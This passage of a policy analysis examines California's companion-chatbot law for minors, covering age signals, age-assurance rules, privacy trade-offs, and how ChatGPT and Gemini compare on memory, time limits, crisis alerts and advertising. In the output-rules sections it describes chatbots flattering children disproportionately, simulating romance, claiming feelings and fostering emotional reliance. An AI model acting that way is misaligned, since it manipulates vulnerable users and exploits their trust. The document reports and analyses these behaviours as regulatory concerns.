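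Limiting the Assistant to adults means fewer searches and perhaps fewer sales, because young people are much of Pinterest's audience. Pinterest promoted the tool by saying that Generation Z feels the app "just gets me". But the limit is the cautious choice for a new product whose answers Pinterest cannot fully predict, so it may reflect ordinary risk management as much as any principle about companionship.

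Pinterest's public statement that it does not build AI to mimic human relationships may matter more than the endorsement. If the company later gives the Assistant a name, a personality and a memory for its users' troubles, journalists and regulators can quote the statement against it. An advertiser or parent who had relied on the statement might also have grounds to complain that Pinterest misled them.

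### The parental controls of November 2026

In late November Pinterest collected its parental controls on one page and added new ones. The update was meant to give parents a simpler way to manage devices and access, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Pinterest simplifies parental controls*. It has three new settings, which Pinterest describes in *Helping families navigate controls for teens on Pinterest* (2026):

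1. Parents can adjust how much AI-generated content appears in a teenager's recommendations.
2. They can adjust the number of notifications, whether these arrive by email, in the app, in a browser or on the phone's screen.
3. They can decide whether videos play automatically.

The page also includes older controls over comments, mentions and personalised advertising, and links to the phone's own settings for screen time and location.

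The first setting covers AI-generated material in a teenager's feed, such as a picture of a bedroom that does not exist. It does not control a chatbot. Engadget's *Pinterest has its own AI assistant now* reports that users had complained for some time that such material made it hard to find real things to buy or save. Pinterest began labelling it in May 2025 and let users reduce it that October. A parent can now make that choice for a teenager and lock it, which seems to be new.

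Parents can lock the settings with a passcode, which Pinterest already offered in 2024. A teenager then needs permission to make any setting on the page less restrictive. Without a passcode, a teenager can presumably change the settings alone. Under Adam's Law, by contrast, a companion chatbot's protective defaults apply to every child until a linked parent relaxes them.

Ready wrote in a 2024 article that parents "don't need more safety settings", because only 39% said they used them. His company has since added three, and the low use he cited is a reason to doubt how much the new page will achieve. A simpler page may persuade more parents to use the controls, and Pinterest says safety does not depend on having the longest list of them. The company does not say how many families use the passcode. The private accounts for under-16s protect far more teenagers, because they work without a parent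 having to do anything.

Pinterest does not link the controls to Adam's Law or any other law. Adam's Law does not require them, because it regulates companion chatbots and these settings mostly govern a feed of pictures and videos. The notification and autoplay settings are closer to the subject of AB 1709, the Californian law on addictive social media features. Rijo reports that penalties under that law can reach $50,000 for each affected child, which would give any company it covers a reason to start work early. But it is unclear whether the law covers Pinterest, and giving parents a switch for a feature would not amount to removing it.

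The controls therefore seem to be part of Pinterest's general work on teenage safety, though the company may also have had other legislation in mind. Pinterest does not mention Ask Pinterest in the announcement, so a parent who read it would still not know whether a 15-year-old can use the app.

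## From autumn 2026: finding out who is a child

Pinterest's claim that only adults can use its Assistant rests mostly on birthdays that users enter themselves. From 1 January 2027, anyone who offers a companion chatbot in California will need better evidence of age, unless they give all users the protections meant for children. Under section 21811 of Adam's Law, the operator first relies on the age signal from the user's device. If the operator cannot determine the user's age that way, it must meet the standard in SB 976, California's 2024 law on addictive social media.

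Few of the systems companies will use to identify children are responses to Adam's Law. Apple and Google first built their age signals for laws elsewhere, and OpenAI and Character.AI were already estimating users' ages when Padilla introduced the bill.

### How the age signal works

On the day he signed Adam's Law, Newsom also signed AB 1856, which amends AB 1043, the law behind the signals. Under the amended text, which CalMatters publishes, a chatbot app establishes a user's age as follows:

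1. An adult who sets up a phone, tablet or computer enters the age or birth date of the person who will mainly use it.
2. When someone downloads and opens the app on that device, the app requests the signal from the operating system or the app store.
3. The app receives one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. It does not receive the birth date.
4. The law then treats the company as knowing the user's bracket, even if the company ignores the signal.

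That knowledge also applies on the company's own website. If a 15-year-old installs a chatbot on her phone and later logs in to the same account in a browser, the company should still treat her as 13 to 15.

In California, users enter their own age on the device and nobody has to check it, whereas Texas and Utah require "commercially reasonable" verification, according to Tech Newsday's *California mandates OS-level age signals for app developers by 2027*. A 16-year-old who sets up his own phone can therefore claim to be 30. The signal is still better than asking for a birthday in every app, because a parent who sets up a phone for a ten-year-old enters the age once and the child cannot give each app a different one. Companies are also not allowed to prompt users to change the age.

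The signal describes the device's main user, so it will be wrong whenever someone else uses the device. For example, a father using his daughter's tablet counts as a child.

#### When a conversation contradicts the signal

A company must normally treat the signal as the main evidence of a user's age. But if it has "clear and convincing" internal information that the user's age is different, it must use that information instead. The law's examples are ages that an account holder supplied, as when a parent enters a child's age on a family account.

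Chatbot companies often hold much more information than that, because users talk about themselves. A company could reasonably doubt a single remark about being 14, which might be a joke or a line from a story, but months of questions about ninth-grade homework and a mother's curfew would be harder to dismiss. The law forbids a company to "willfully disregard" such information but does not clearly require it to search for it. A company could argue that it does not know what is in millions of unread chat logs, though the argument is weaker if it already scans those logs for other purposes.

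The liability rules may discourage companies from looking for more evidence of a user's age. The Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation of AB 1043 and up to $7,500 for an intentional one, but a company that makes a good-faith effort to comply is not liable for an erroneous age signal. Relying on the signal is therefore fairly safe, while collecting more evidence could give a company information it has to act on.

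#### Devices that send no signal

Many devices will not send a signal on 1 January. For a device set up before 2027, the maker of the operating system has until July to offer a way of entering an age. The setup screen on a new device must require an age, but the owner of an older device need only be allowed to enter one. An owner who ignores the request may leave the device without a signal indefinitely. Open-source operating systems are exempt, so some computers may never send one.

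People who use a chatbot only in a browser are probably a larger group. An earlier version of AB 1856 would have extended the signals to browsers and websites, but the Legislature dropped that plan, according to *California Steps Back From Dangerous Expansion of its Age-Gating Law* (2026) by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had opposed the extension. Dropping it has a drawback for chatbot users, because under Adam's Law someone whose browser sends no signal moves on to the second step, where the company may ask for a face scan or an identity document.

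### What Apple and Google have built

Apple and Google make the operating systems on nearly all phones, so the first step depends largely on them. Each has built an interface that lets apps request a user's age range.

Apple's Declared Age Range API, announced in June 2025 and released with iOS 26, gives apps a user's age range without revealing a birth date, according to PPC Land. In a February 2025 white paper, Apple had argued that apps should check ages and the app store should not, which is close to the opposite of what Pinterest wants. Under AB 1043, Apple has to collect the user's age and pass on the age bracket, and the app's maker has to act on it. Apple tells developers that they are solely responsible for making sure their apps comply with the law.

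In its basic form, the interface asks people whether they want to share their age range. That would presumably not be enough in California, where the operating system must send the bracket when an app requests it. Apple has already built a stricter version for other states. Biometric Update's *Apple updates Declared Age Range API* reports that Apple planned to share the age category whenever an app requested it, for new accounts in Utah from May 2026 and in Louisiana from July 2026. The update also lets an app check whether a legal age requirement applies to the user. An Apple engineer told a developer in *Declared Age Range API* that Apple also confirms the account holder's age where the law requires it.

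Google's equivalent, the Play Age Signals API, began returning signals for users in Brazil on 17 March 2026. Its default age ranges, listed in Google's *Use Play Age Signals API (beta)*, are 0 to 12, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 and over, the same four brackets as in California's law. It works on phones and tablets running Android 6.0 or later, so few Android devices will be too old to use it.

Google refreshes a stored signal between two and eight weeks after a user's birthday, so a chatbot's records might still list someone as a child for up to eight weeks after they turn 18. The delay errs on the side of caution. It also slightly protects privacy, because a change of age bracket on the birthday itself would reveal the exact date to the app.

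Both companies had these tools working before California's deadline, and adapting them should take little new engineering. The chatbot companies have more to do, because they must connect the signal to each account, decide what happens when it conflicts with the age already on file, and change the product accordingly.

### The rules for everyone else

If no signal settles whether a user is a child, the operator must have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor". The phrase comes from SB 976, which bars social media companies from giving minors addictive feeds without a parent's consent. California's Attorney General has to write the detailed rules, which Eichen and Leong expect to set the standard for chatbots too.

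The Department proposed its rules on 15 May 2026. Jones Day's *California Attorney General Publishes Proposed Regulations Implementing Social Media Addiction Law* (2026) lists the methods a company could use:

- biological or behavioural signals, which include estimates from a face or from how someone uses a service;
- verified information other than age;
- cryptographic techniques, which can confirm that a user is an adult without revealing anything else;
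- government identity documents;
- any method that satisfies ISO/IEC 27566, an international standard for age assurance.

A company could not rely on a user's claim to be an adult, or on terms of service that ban minors. The California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons* explains that children can easily get past both, and cites studies that found millions of under-13s on services meant for people 13 and over. A company also could not rely on payment methods that minors can use. If it scans faces, it would have to check that the face belongs to a live person, not a photograph or recorded video.

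The rules are somewhat inconsistent. A company isn't allowed to rely on a false birth date that a teenager types into its chatbot's website, but if he types the same date into his new phone, the company receives it as a signal and normally must rely on it. The Department accepts this because AB 1043 makes the signal count as actual knowledge. Presumably the reasoning is that a parent usually sets up a child's phone, which is probably true of ten-year-olds but less so of 17-year-olds.

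The proposed rules are stricter than AB 1043 about clues to a user's age. A company's decision about whether a user is a minor would have to be reasonable given everything it knows about the user, including what it has inferred for marketing. If its advertising system has classed someone as a likely teenager, the company could not simply treat that person as an adult. An inconclusive age check would not count as proof that a user is an adult. Companies would also have to provide a way to report that a user is a minor, and investigate those reports.

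Several of the rules protect adults. A company could never make an identity document the only way to prove age. It would have to collect as little data as possible, use it only to comply with the rules and delete it immediately afterwards. An adult mistaken for a child could send more evidence and would receive a written decision with reasons. Adam's Law borrows the standard for determining age, but it is unclear whether it also imposes these other duties.

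The second step also gives less information than the first, because it shows whether someone is an adult but not whether a minor is 15 or 17. Adam's Law allows some leeway on memory from 16 and requires that parents be able to block access for younger children. A company that identifies a minor on its website would therefore need another way to find out the child's age bracket, or it could give all minors the settings for the youngest.

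#### The rules are not yet final

SB 976 requires the Attorney General to adopt the rules by 1 January 2027. On 24 November, *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect* (Alajaji, 2026) still gave that date as the start of both SB 976's age requirement and AB 1043. But in late November the California Department of Justice was still considering public comments, according to its *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)*. Another state office must then review the rules within 30 working days. If it received them in early December and took all of that time, it would finish in mid-January. Any substantial change would add at least 15 days for further comments.

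A delay would not postpone the duty. Companies would still have to make a "reasonable" determination, without a final list of what counts as reasonable. Most would probably follow the May draft.

SB 976 lets a company use age data to comply with that law or "another applicable law", but the draft leaves out the second part. FPF, a data privacy think tank, warned the Department that companies might have to check the same person twice. A company that runs both a social network and a chatbot, such as Meta, might establish that an Instagram user is an adult and then be unable to use the result for its chatbot. That would seem inconsistent with Adam's Law, which tells operators to rely on a determination made under SB 976.

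Checking ages need not cost a large company much. The California Department of Justice's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) estimates that operators with the largest user bases will spend an average of $82,707 on age checks and $5,490 on reporting in the first year. The Department expects smaller companies to pay relatively more at first if they don't already have a system. Companies may also be able to use one system in several states. Colorado's 2026 chatbot law also requires age estimation, and Eichen and Leong say its draft rules would accept largely the same techniques.

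### How chatbot companies estimate age

OpenAI began introducing age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026. It estimates a user's age from how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active, how they use ChatGPT over time and what age they have given. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies its settings for teenagers. Adults wrongly given these settings can appeal by submitting a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company that verifies ages.

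This fits the draft rules fairly well, because they accept behavioural signals and OpenAI is already cautious when a result is inconclusive. The selfie matters because people can use it instead of an identity document.

Character.AI also built its own model, which infers age partly from the characters a user picks. This is a sensible signal, since a 13-year-old and a 40-year-old probably pick different characters. But teenagers can easily get round it once they know about it, and they have a strong reason to try because the company has closed open-ended chat to them. The model may also misclassify an adult who likes cartoon characters as a child. Character.AI also uses Persona for people who need to prove their age.

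Other companies rely on similar methods. Meta's age prediction can override a user's claim to be an adult, as it did when Meta closed its AI characters to teenagers. In 2025 Google began estimating the ages of American account holders from information such as their searches and the kinds of YouTube videos they watch. Anthropic admits only adults to its chatbot, Claude. In late 2025 it asked users to confirm that they were at least 18 and used software to flag conversations in which someone said they were younger. If Claude counts as a companion chatbot, asking users to confirm their age will not be enough by itself in California.

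Companies will still need their own age estimates after the signals arrive, because some people will use browsers or older devices. An estimate could also show that a signal is false, though a 60% chance that a user is 15 is hardly clear and convincing information.

### How often the checks are wrong

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests software that estimates age from photographs of faces. EFF (2025), which argued against age checks in its comments on the SB 976 rules, cited false positive rates above 40% for 17-year-olds, where a false positive is a minor mistaken for an adult. Seventeen is the hardest age to get right, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the software recognises a 12-year-old. But 17-year-olds are children under Adam's Law, and face estimation alone would mistake many of them for adults.

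EFF also cited evidence that such systems misjudged people of Indigenous or South-East Asian background and took longer to produce results for them. The draft rules would require a company to reduce any such differences it knows of before relying on a method.

NIST's figures cover faces and don't measure how well OpenAI or Character.AI can infer age from behaviour. The accuracy of the device signal depends on how many families enter a true birth date.

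Even a much more accurate system would make many mistakes, because most users are adults. Suppose a chatbot has one million users, 10% of them children, and its age check is wrong for 5% of children and 5% of adults.

| | Treated as children | Treated as adults |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 children | 95,000 | 5,000 |
| 900,000 adults | 45,000 | 855,000 |

The system misses 5,000 children. It also flags 140,000 people as children, and 45,000 of them, about a third, are adults.

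A company can miss fewer children by flagging more people, such as anyone who might be under 25. If this cut the error rate to 1% for children but raised it to 15% for adults, the system would miss only 1,000 children, but it would flag 135,000 adults, more than the 99,000 children it caught.

The draft rules favour the more cautious system, because a company would have to publish figures on how well its method identifies minors, but not on how many adults it wrongly flags. In the example, the company could advertise that it catches 99% of children. How much the wrongly flagged adults minded would depend on the product. On ChatGPT they would get the settings for teenagers until they appealed. On Character.AI they would lose open-ended chat, which is the main reason to use the app.

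### The privacy objection

These adults can correct the mistake only by giving the company more information. If all 45,000 in the first example appealed, the company or its contractor would handle 45,000 selfies or identity documents, even though the system was meant to spare people such checks. A large share of these adults would probably be young. A 19-year-old who looks 16 may also fail the selfie check and have to show a document.

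EFF objects to all age checks. It argues that nobody should have to prove their age to use the internet, because every method makes people hand over personal information that ties their offline identity to what they do online. Others can then leak, steal or misuse that information. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* mentions one such leak, in which a breach at the messaging service Discord exposed 70,000 photo IDs.

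Anonymity arguably matters more with a chatbot than with a social network, because people ask chatbots about illnesses, affairs and debts that they would not mention to a friend. A record linking those conversations to a passport would be unusually damaging if it leaked, and knowing that it exists might stop some people from asking for help they need.

Supporters of the Californian approach reply that an age bracket reveals far less than an identity document. Senator Padilla's office calls the signal "privacy protective", and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026) describes it as "non-identifying". An identity document shows a name, a face, an exact birth date and often an address, while a signal of "16 to 17" fits hundreds of thousands of Californians. AB 1043 also limits the operating system to sending the minimum information necessary and bars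 app makers from passing the signal to others for unrelated purposes. According to its *Play Age Signals overview*, Google also contractually bans using the signal for advertising or profiling and can remove an app that breaks the ban.

EFF accepts that AB 1043 doesn't require anyone to verify ages, but worries that the threat of penalties will push Apple and Google to do so anyway. The law's good-faith protection weakens this argument, because it covers operating systems and app stores that pass on a wrong age. EFF's concern about data collection is harder to answer. The signal gives each app very little information, but every app maker covered by AB 1043 has to request it, whether or not its app poses any risk to children. The developer of a calculator app, for example, will learn that a child is using it.

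The reply works well for apps but much less well for the web, where a company may end up asking users to show their face or a document. On the web, the case for Adam's Law depends on the SB 976 rules, which privacy groups disagree about. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) "applauds" the draft and thinks it protects both privacy and free expression. That view is plausible largely because of the draft's limits on collecting and keeping data. If those limits turn out not to bind chatbot companies, or if the final version weakens them, EFF's objection will be much stronger.

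## Since September 2026: redesigning chatbots feature by feature

Once a company knows that a user is a child, Adam's Law governs what its chatbot may remember and say, how long the child can use it and how the company may advertise to them. These rules, in sections 21812(d) and 21813, take effect on 1 July 2027. OpenAI and Google had adopted some of them before Newsom signed the law. The biggest remaining changes for ChatGPT concern memory and time limits. In late 2026, OpenAI generally left memory on for teenagers and suggested breaks instead of enforcing a time limit.

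### What companies have said since the signing

Few companies seem to have explained publicly how they will meet the rules. OpenAI has talked mainly about the negotiations over the bill. Its spokesperson told Forlini in September that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved" in them, each with its own arguments. That claim is not conclusive, because OpenAI had some interest in sharing responsibility for a text that legislators had weakened in its final days.

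Forlini adds that Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the law because it does not admit users under 18. This overstates the exemption. Anthropic would avoid all the rules on product design, but the law's duties concerning users' ages still apply to adults-only companies.

McQue (2026) reported on 18 September, in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, that Google was also pushing for loopholes in such laws and that technology companies wanted states to exempt some of their key products. Adam's Law does not exempt general-purpose chatbots, so Google would need an amendment or a court to read the law's definition narrowly to keep Gemini outside it.

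OpenAI kept editing its help pages during the autumn. Neither the October version of *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* nor the December version of *ChatGPT for Teens* mentions Adam's Law, so nothing on either page counts as a declared response to it.

OpenAI announced the larger redesign before the bill was signed. On 18 August, the day after legislators amended the bill to restrict romantic and manipulative answers, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version of ChatGPT for users under 18. OpenAI's new rules covered much of the same conduct. Ten days later, in its letter to Newsom, the company cited the product as an example of protections that apply to teenagers automatically. The timing suggests that OpenAI had the bill in mind, but the company described the launch as the next step in a year of work on teenage safety and did not attribute it to the bill.

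Google's rules for Gemini are even older. Google's *A roadmap for safer generative AI for young people*, adapted from a speech in Dublin in March 2026, describes protections against Gemini claiming to be sentient, simulating romance or flirting. Users under 18 cannot turn off Gemini's additional safeguards, according to Google's *6 takeaways from our “Growing Up in the Digital Age” Summit*. Google also announced that Gemini would refer users to a support hotline when a conversation raised concern. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* links the timing of that change to lawsuits against Google and its rivals.

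Meta AI, Snapchat's My AI and Microsoft's Copilot will have to follow the same rules if they meet the law's definition of a companion chatbot and are open to teenagers in California. Before the law passed, Meta had trained Meta AI to refuse romantic conversations with teenagers and had begun alerting supervising parents to signs of self-harm.

### ChatGPT and Gemini against the rules

The table compares the main rules with what OpenAI and Google offer teenagers. The timing of ChatGPT's break reminders comes from NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026), and the information on Gemini's memory comes from Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. A chatbot may still have a feature marked "Not stated".

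| Rule from 1 July 2027 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off by default | OpenAI, October 2026: on where available, though it may be off in some regions | Google, undated: not available to under-18s |
| Push notifications off by default | Not stated | Not stated |
| One hour per session, two hours per day | NBC Palm Springs, August 2026: a break reminder after 90 minutes' use within three hours | Not stated |
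| Only a linked parent can change the defaults | OpenAI, October 2026: a linked parent controls many settings, but the teenager can unlink | Google, undated: parents of under-13s can turn Gemini on or off |
| Crisis referral, and a parental alert or direct helpline access in an emergency | OpenAI, October 2026: alerts to a linked parent after human review | KQED, spring 2026: hotline referral |
| No simulated romance | OpenAI, August 2026: no romantic language | Google, March 2026: no simulated romance or flirting |
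| No claims of feeling | OpenAI, August 2026: no suggestion of feelings or consciousness | Google, March 2026: no explicit claims of sentience |
| No encouragement of emotional reliance | OpenAI, August 2026: no encouragement of emotional dependence | Google, March 2026: avoids acting like a companion |
| No disproportionate flattery | Not stated | Google, March 2026: Gemini 3 less sycophantic in Google's own evaluations |
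| Limits on advertising | OpenAI, undated: no ads for teenagers | Not stated |

Most entries under romance, feelings and reliance describe what a company wants its model to do. A model can still break its developer's rules. Adam's Law requires only "reasonable measures" to prevent each forbidden output, so a single bad answer would not necessarily violate it.

### Memory

Memory across conversations must be off by default, but the law's definition of memory excludes information a company needs to keep the child safe, identify the user or apply their preferences, including educational settings. With memory off, a chatbot could still remember that a 13-year-old wants short explanations, but it could not bring up what she said last week about being lonely.

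The rule is looser for users of 16 and 17 in two ways:

- **Saved chats.** A teenager can reopen an old conversation and continue it, provided that the company does not use stored conversations to build a lasting profile of her.
- **Memory with safeguards.** A company may switch memory on by default if it has effective controls to stop memory from weakening its other protections. It could, for instance, prevent the chatbot from recalling or extending earlier conversations on topics that it has identified as especially risky for children. It could also use technical controls backed by research, such as a limit on the length of a conversation.

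The second exception depends heavily on the company's judgement, because the law does not list the risky topics. A company that lists suicide and eating disorders but omits loneliness could let its chatbot return to a teenager's loneliness every day, though an auditor could question that choice.

The exception for saved chats also makes it unclear whether younger children may reopen theirs. A child who returns to a chat about last night's essay is arguably continuing one conversation, which does not involve memory. But if that were true at every age, legislators would not have needed an exception for 16- and 17-year-olds. A cautious company might therefore stop a 15-year-old from continuing old chats unless a linked parent allowed it, which would be inconvenient for schoolwork.

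OpenAI has defended memory more openly than any other feature. In her post of 31 August, O'Leary argued that memory helps ChatGPT apply safeguards consistently, recognise worrying patterns and support projects that last for weeks. The safety argument is sound, since a chatbot without memory cannot tell that a teenager has mentioned skipping meals five times this month. But the law already lets companies use information necessary for a child's safety, so they can look for such patterns without also letting the chatbot draw on a child's confidences in ordinary conversation.

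The argument about learning is stronger for 13- to 15-year-olds, who would have to explain a long project again each time unless a parent switched memory on. OpenAI may still hope to change this rule. In its letter to Newsom, the company called memory "integral" to the teenage version and said that work during implementation could "improve key provisions", but it did not say which ones.

By July, OpenAI would have to turn memory off by default for Californians aged 13 to 15. It could leave memory on for those aged 16 and 17 if its controls were good enough.

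Google may have less to do. According to its help page, under-18s cannot use Gemini's saved information or have it refer to past chats "for now". Google was still releasing the feature gradually when the page was written, so the restriction may have changed. If it remains, Gemini would satisfy the default, but the law also requires controls that let parents adjust each default setting. Read literally, that would require Google to build a memory feature for teenagers so that parents could turn it on. Google could reasonably answer that it does not offer teenagers the feature, so there is no setting to adjust.

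### Notifications and time limits

The simplest rule is that push notifications must be off until a linked parent turns them on. The law makes no exception for a study reminder or a message that a long task is finished. OpenAI lists no parental control for notifications to the teenager, so the company would need to add one if ChatGPT sends them.

Time limits require more work. ChatGPT suggests a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs, but a teenager can ignore the suggestion. Under Adam's Law, a teenager's session would have to end after one hour.

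The difference is larger over a whole day. A teenager who used ChatGPT for 80 minutes at the start of every three-hour period would never reach the 90 minutes within three hours that trigger the reminder. Over 15 waking hours, that teenager would use ChatGPT for 400 minutes (5 × 80), compared with the law's default limit of 120 minutes.

ChatGPT's Quiet Hours, which are off by default, block access only at set times. A parent can use them to block ChatGPT from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., for example, but not to limit a teenager to two hours a day. To enforce the daily limit, OpenAI would need to count a teenager's use across the phone app and the website. The limit covers all the companion chatbots one company controls, so Meta would presumably have to add up conversations with its assistant on Instagram and WhatsApp.

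The law does not define a "continuous" session, so companies will have to choose how long a pause must be to start a new one. If two minutes is enough, a teenager could use the whole daily allowance almost without a break, and the hourly limit would have little effect.

Companies must also tell children that they are talking to AI, and repeat this periodically during any extended conversation. ChatGPT is close to meeting this rule. Its break reminders for teenagers stress that it is an AI and that they don't have to answer straight away, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. The second message is useful because people can feel rude leaving a conversation, even with a machine. But some teenagers never trigger the reminders, so OpenAI could not rely on them to meet the rule.

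### Who can change the settings

Only a linked parent may change the protective defaults, so they stay in place if no parent is linked. With ChatGPT, by contrast, a teenager can refuse to link accounts and still use the chatbot, and either the parent or the teenager can end a link at any time. If the teenager ends it, OpenAI notifies the parent, but the parent can no longer control the settings or receive safety alerts.

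Adam's Law does not forbid a teenager from unlinking from a parent, but OpenAI would have to make sure that the teenager gained nothing by it. If a mother had extended her son's daily limit from two hours to three and he then unlinked, the limit should return to two, because no linked parent would remain to authorise the extension.

The requirement that parents be able to disable access for users under 16 is harder to meet. The control would be pointless if a 14-year-old could cancel it by unlinking their account. OpenAI's parental controls include no such switch, although a parent might get a similar result by scheduling Quiet Hours all day. Google lets parents turn Gemini off for children under 13 through Family Link, its tool for supervising children's accounts. But children can use Gemini with a personal account they manage themselves once they turn 13, so Google would need to give Californian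 parents a switch for 13- to 15-year-olds.

One existing ChatGPT control could let parents turn off protections that Adam's Law requires. Linking a parent's account to a teenager's adds a filter called "Reduce sensitive content", which covers sexual and romantic role-play, graphic material and extreme beauty ideals. OpenAI says a parent may be able to turn this filter off, while other protections for teenagers stay on. Under Adam's Law, parents can relax the default settings but cannot waive the rules on forbidden outputs, so OpenAI would have to keep blocking simulated romantic interest in a child even after a parent turns the filter off.

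Companies must also promote their parental controls with reminders, updates and tutorials, but the law sets no target for how many families use them.

### Crisis referrals and alerts to parents

A chatbot open to children must refer a child at risk of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service. If the threat is credible and imminent, the company must also alert a linked parent or give the child a quick way to connect directly to a crisis line such as 988, the national number.

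ChatGPT already sends alerts to linked parents when trained reviewers find a serious concern about self-harm. In August, OpenAI added alerts about possible eating disorders, which Adam's Law does not require. Alerts briefly describe the kind of concern but do not include the conversation. OpenAI warns parents that the system does not monitor conversations in real time and may miss some concerns.

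The law requires the company to tell the child that it is notifying the parent, and to consider whether notifying the parent could endanger the child, as it might if a teenager's distress comes from a violent father. OpenAI's description of these alerts mentions neither requirement. Its reviewers may already consider the danger to the child, but by July the company will need a documented procedure.

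Google's hotline referral seems to meet the basic duty. For an imminent threat, Google would also need to alert parents or connect the teenager directly to a crisis line. A phone number that the teenager has to copy and dial would probably not be enough.

### What the chatbot may say

The law lists 14 kinds of output that a company must take reasonable measures to prevent. Some are obviously dangerous, such as encouraging self-harm, drug use or disordered eating. Others concern the relationship between the chatbot and the child, and those rules are harder to put into practice.

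**Romance.** A chatbot may not express or simulate romantic interest in a child. OpenAI and Google had rules against this before the law. Homework should rarely be a problem, because a love sonnet written for an English class doesn't express romantic interest in the pupil. Rehearsing *Romeo and Juliet* with a chatbot playing Romeo is closer to what the law prohibits, so a cautious developer might have the chatbot read the scene as a narrator.

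**Claims of feeling.** A chatbot may not claim to be sentient, conscious, human or capable of emotion. OpenAI's rule is broader than the law, because ChatGPT should not even imply to teenagers that it has feelings. The Next Web reports that ChatGPT should not call itself a friend either, although Altman has said it can act like one. Google's roadmap bans "explicit" claims of sentience, which might allow "I missed you", but its help page for parents describes wider filters against claims of human emotion. A court would be unlikely to treat polite phrases such as "I'm sorry to hear that" as claims to have feelings.

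**Flattery.** Adam's Law prohibits praise that is excessive and "disproportionate to the context". OpenAI's launch announcement includes no specific rule on flattering teenagers. Google warns parents that Gemini's answers "can sometimes seem overly encouraging or supportive". A lawyer could quote that warning to show that Google knew of the problem, though Google could point to the progress it reports with Gemini 3.

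The law does not define how much praise is too much. One workable method of measuring it, similar to Cheng and colleagues', would be to have teachers and the chatbot comment on the same hundred school essays and compare how often each calls a weak essay excellent. The results would give an auditor firmer evidence than a developer's promise that the model is less sycophantic.

**Medical advice.** A chatbot may not try to diagnose or treat a child unless it is a regulated medical device. This could cause trouble for ChatGPT's Health feature, which is on by default and lets eligible American teenagers connect medical records and data from Apple's Health app. Explaining what a blood test measures is probably acceptable. Telling a 15-year-old that her own results suggest anaemia looks much more like a diagnosis, though many people would want that kind of answer from the feature. OpenAI would have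 to restrict those answers or close Health to Californian teenagers.

**Pressure to return or spend money.** A chatbot may not discourage a child from taking breaks, tell her that she needs to return often or present a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. It also may not encourage her to hide her chatbot use or get around parental controls. These rules matter most for companion apps that sell gifts or upgrades for a character. Companies that make general-purpose assistants should find them easier to follow.

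### Advertising and data

Adam's Law permits some advertising to children inside a chatbot. To choose ads, a company may use a child's age, approximate location and device, along with any interest in goods or services that the child expresses during the session. It may not target ads using personal information from the conversation or the child's activity on other companies' sites, and it may not build an advertising profile of the child. It must clearly label every ad.

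If a 15-year-old asks which running shoes suit flat feet, the company could show her a labelled advertisement for running shoes. If she writes that she hates her body, the company could not use that to show her a diet product, because she has revealed something personal without expressing interest in buying anything. Many conversations will be less clear. A girl who asks which foods help people lose weight might be interested in a product, but she might also have an eating disorder.

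ChatGPT should meet these rules easily for now. It may show ads to adults on its free version or its cheaper Go subscription, but OpenAI does "not currently" show them to teenagers on any plan, wording that leaves the company free to start later.

OpenAI could have more difficulty with how it trains its models. From July, a company may use children's personal information from a chatbot only as needed to provide or maintain a service the child requested, protect users and the service, or meet legal obligations. A ChatGPT setting called "Improve the model for everyone" determines whether OpenAI can use a teenager's conversations to improve its models. The October version of OpenAI's help page lists the setting as on by default, but another version lists it as off, so the company may have changed the default.

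If the setting is on, OpenAI would have to argue that training future models is necessary to maintain the service a child is using today. That argument seems weak for most conversations, though using a few flagged ones to improve how models respond to suicidal users might count as protecting safety. Removing personal details first would also help OpenAI's case, because the restriction covers only personal information. The rule matters because teenagers share such information with chatbots. Common Sense Media found that 24% of those who used AI companions had shared private information such as their real name, location or secrets.

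### A 16-year-old with no linked parent

Suppose that in October 2027 a 16-year-old in Sacramento uses a general-purpose chatbot that meets the definition of a companion chatbot. Her phone reports that she is 16 or 17, and she has not linked her account to a parent's.

A girl over 15 asks a chatbot for help with chemistry at 4 p.m. Because of her age, she can reopen last week's conversation about it. If the company has adequate controls, the chatbot may also remember from other conversations that she finds equations hard. Otherwise, memory stays off and she cannot switch it on. Only a parent can change the default, so a literal reading of the law would also stop her from switching memory off where it is on, which legislators are very unlikely to have intended.

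The session ends at 5 p.m. She has an hour left for the day, and with no linked parent nobody can give her more.

At 10 p.m. she comes back and writes that her friends have stopped speaking to her and that she feels stupid. The chatbot may comfort her. Adam's Law expressly allows age-appropriate information about bullying, and it does not forbid sympathy. The difficulty is in the ban on "encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support". Consider four possible answers:

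1. **"That sounds painful. Is there an adult at school you trust?"** This offers sympathy and directs her to someone else, so it is almost certainly acceptable.
2. **"You can talk to me about this whenever you like."** From a teacher this would be ordinary kindness. From a chatbot it invites her to return for emotional support, and a prosecutor could call that encouragement. The company could reply that the answer only tells her the service is available.
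3. **"Your friends don't understand you the way I do."** This claims a special understanding of her and encourages her to rely on the chatbot. The law covers both.
4. **"Try breathing out slowly for six seconds."** Taken alone, this is harmless advice. If it works, she may come back every night and ask for help calming down.

The fourth answer shows the limits of a rule about outputs. The girl could come to depend on the chatbot without being encouraged to, because each answer was useful and the chatbot was always available. The law's time limits may do more to reduce this dependence than its list of forbidden outputs.

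A chatbot needs some memory to notice the pattern and suggest, after ten nights, that she might speak to a counsellor. The company could rely on the safety exception to record that she has repeatedly come back in distress, without letting the chatbot recall what she said. The company would be wise to have people with clinical training decide when that record should change the chatbot's answers.

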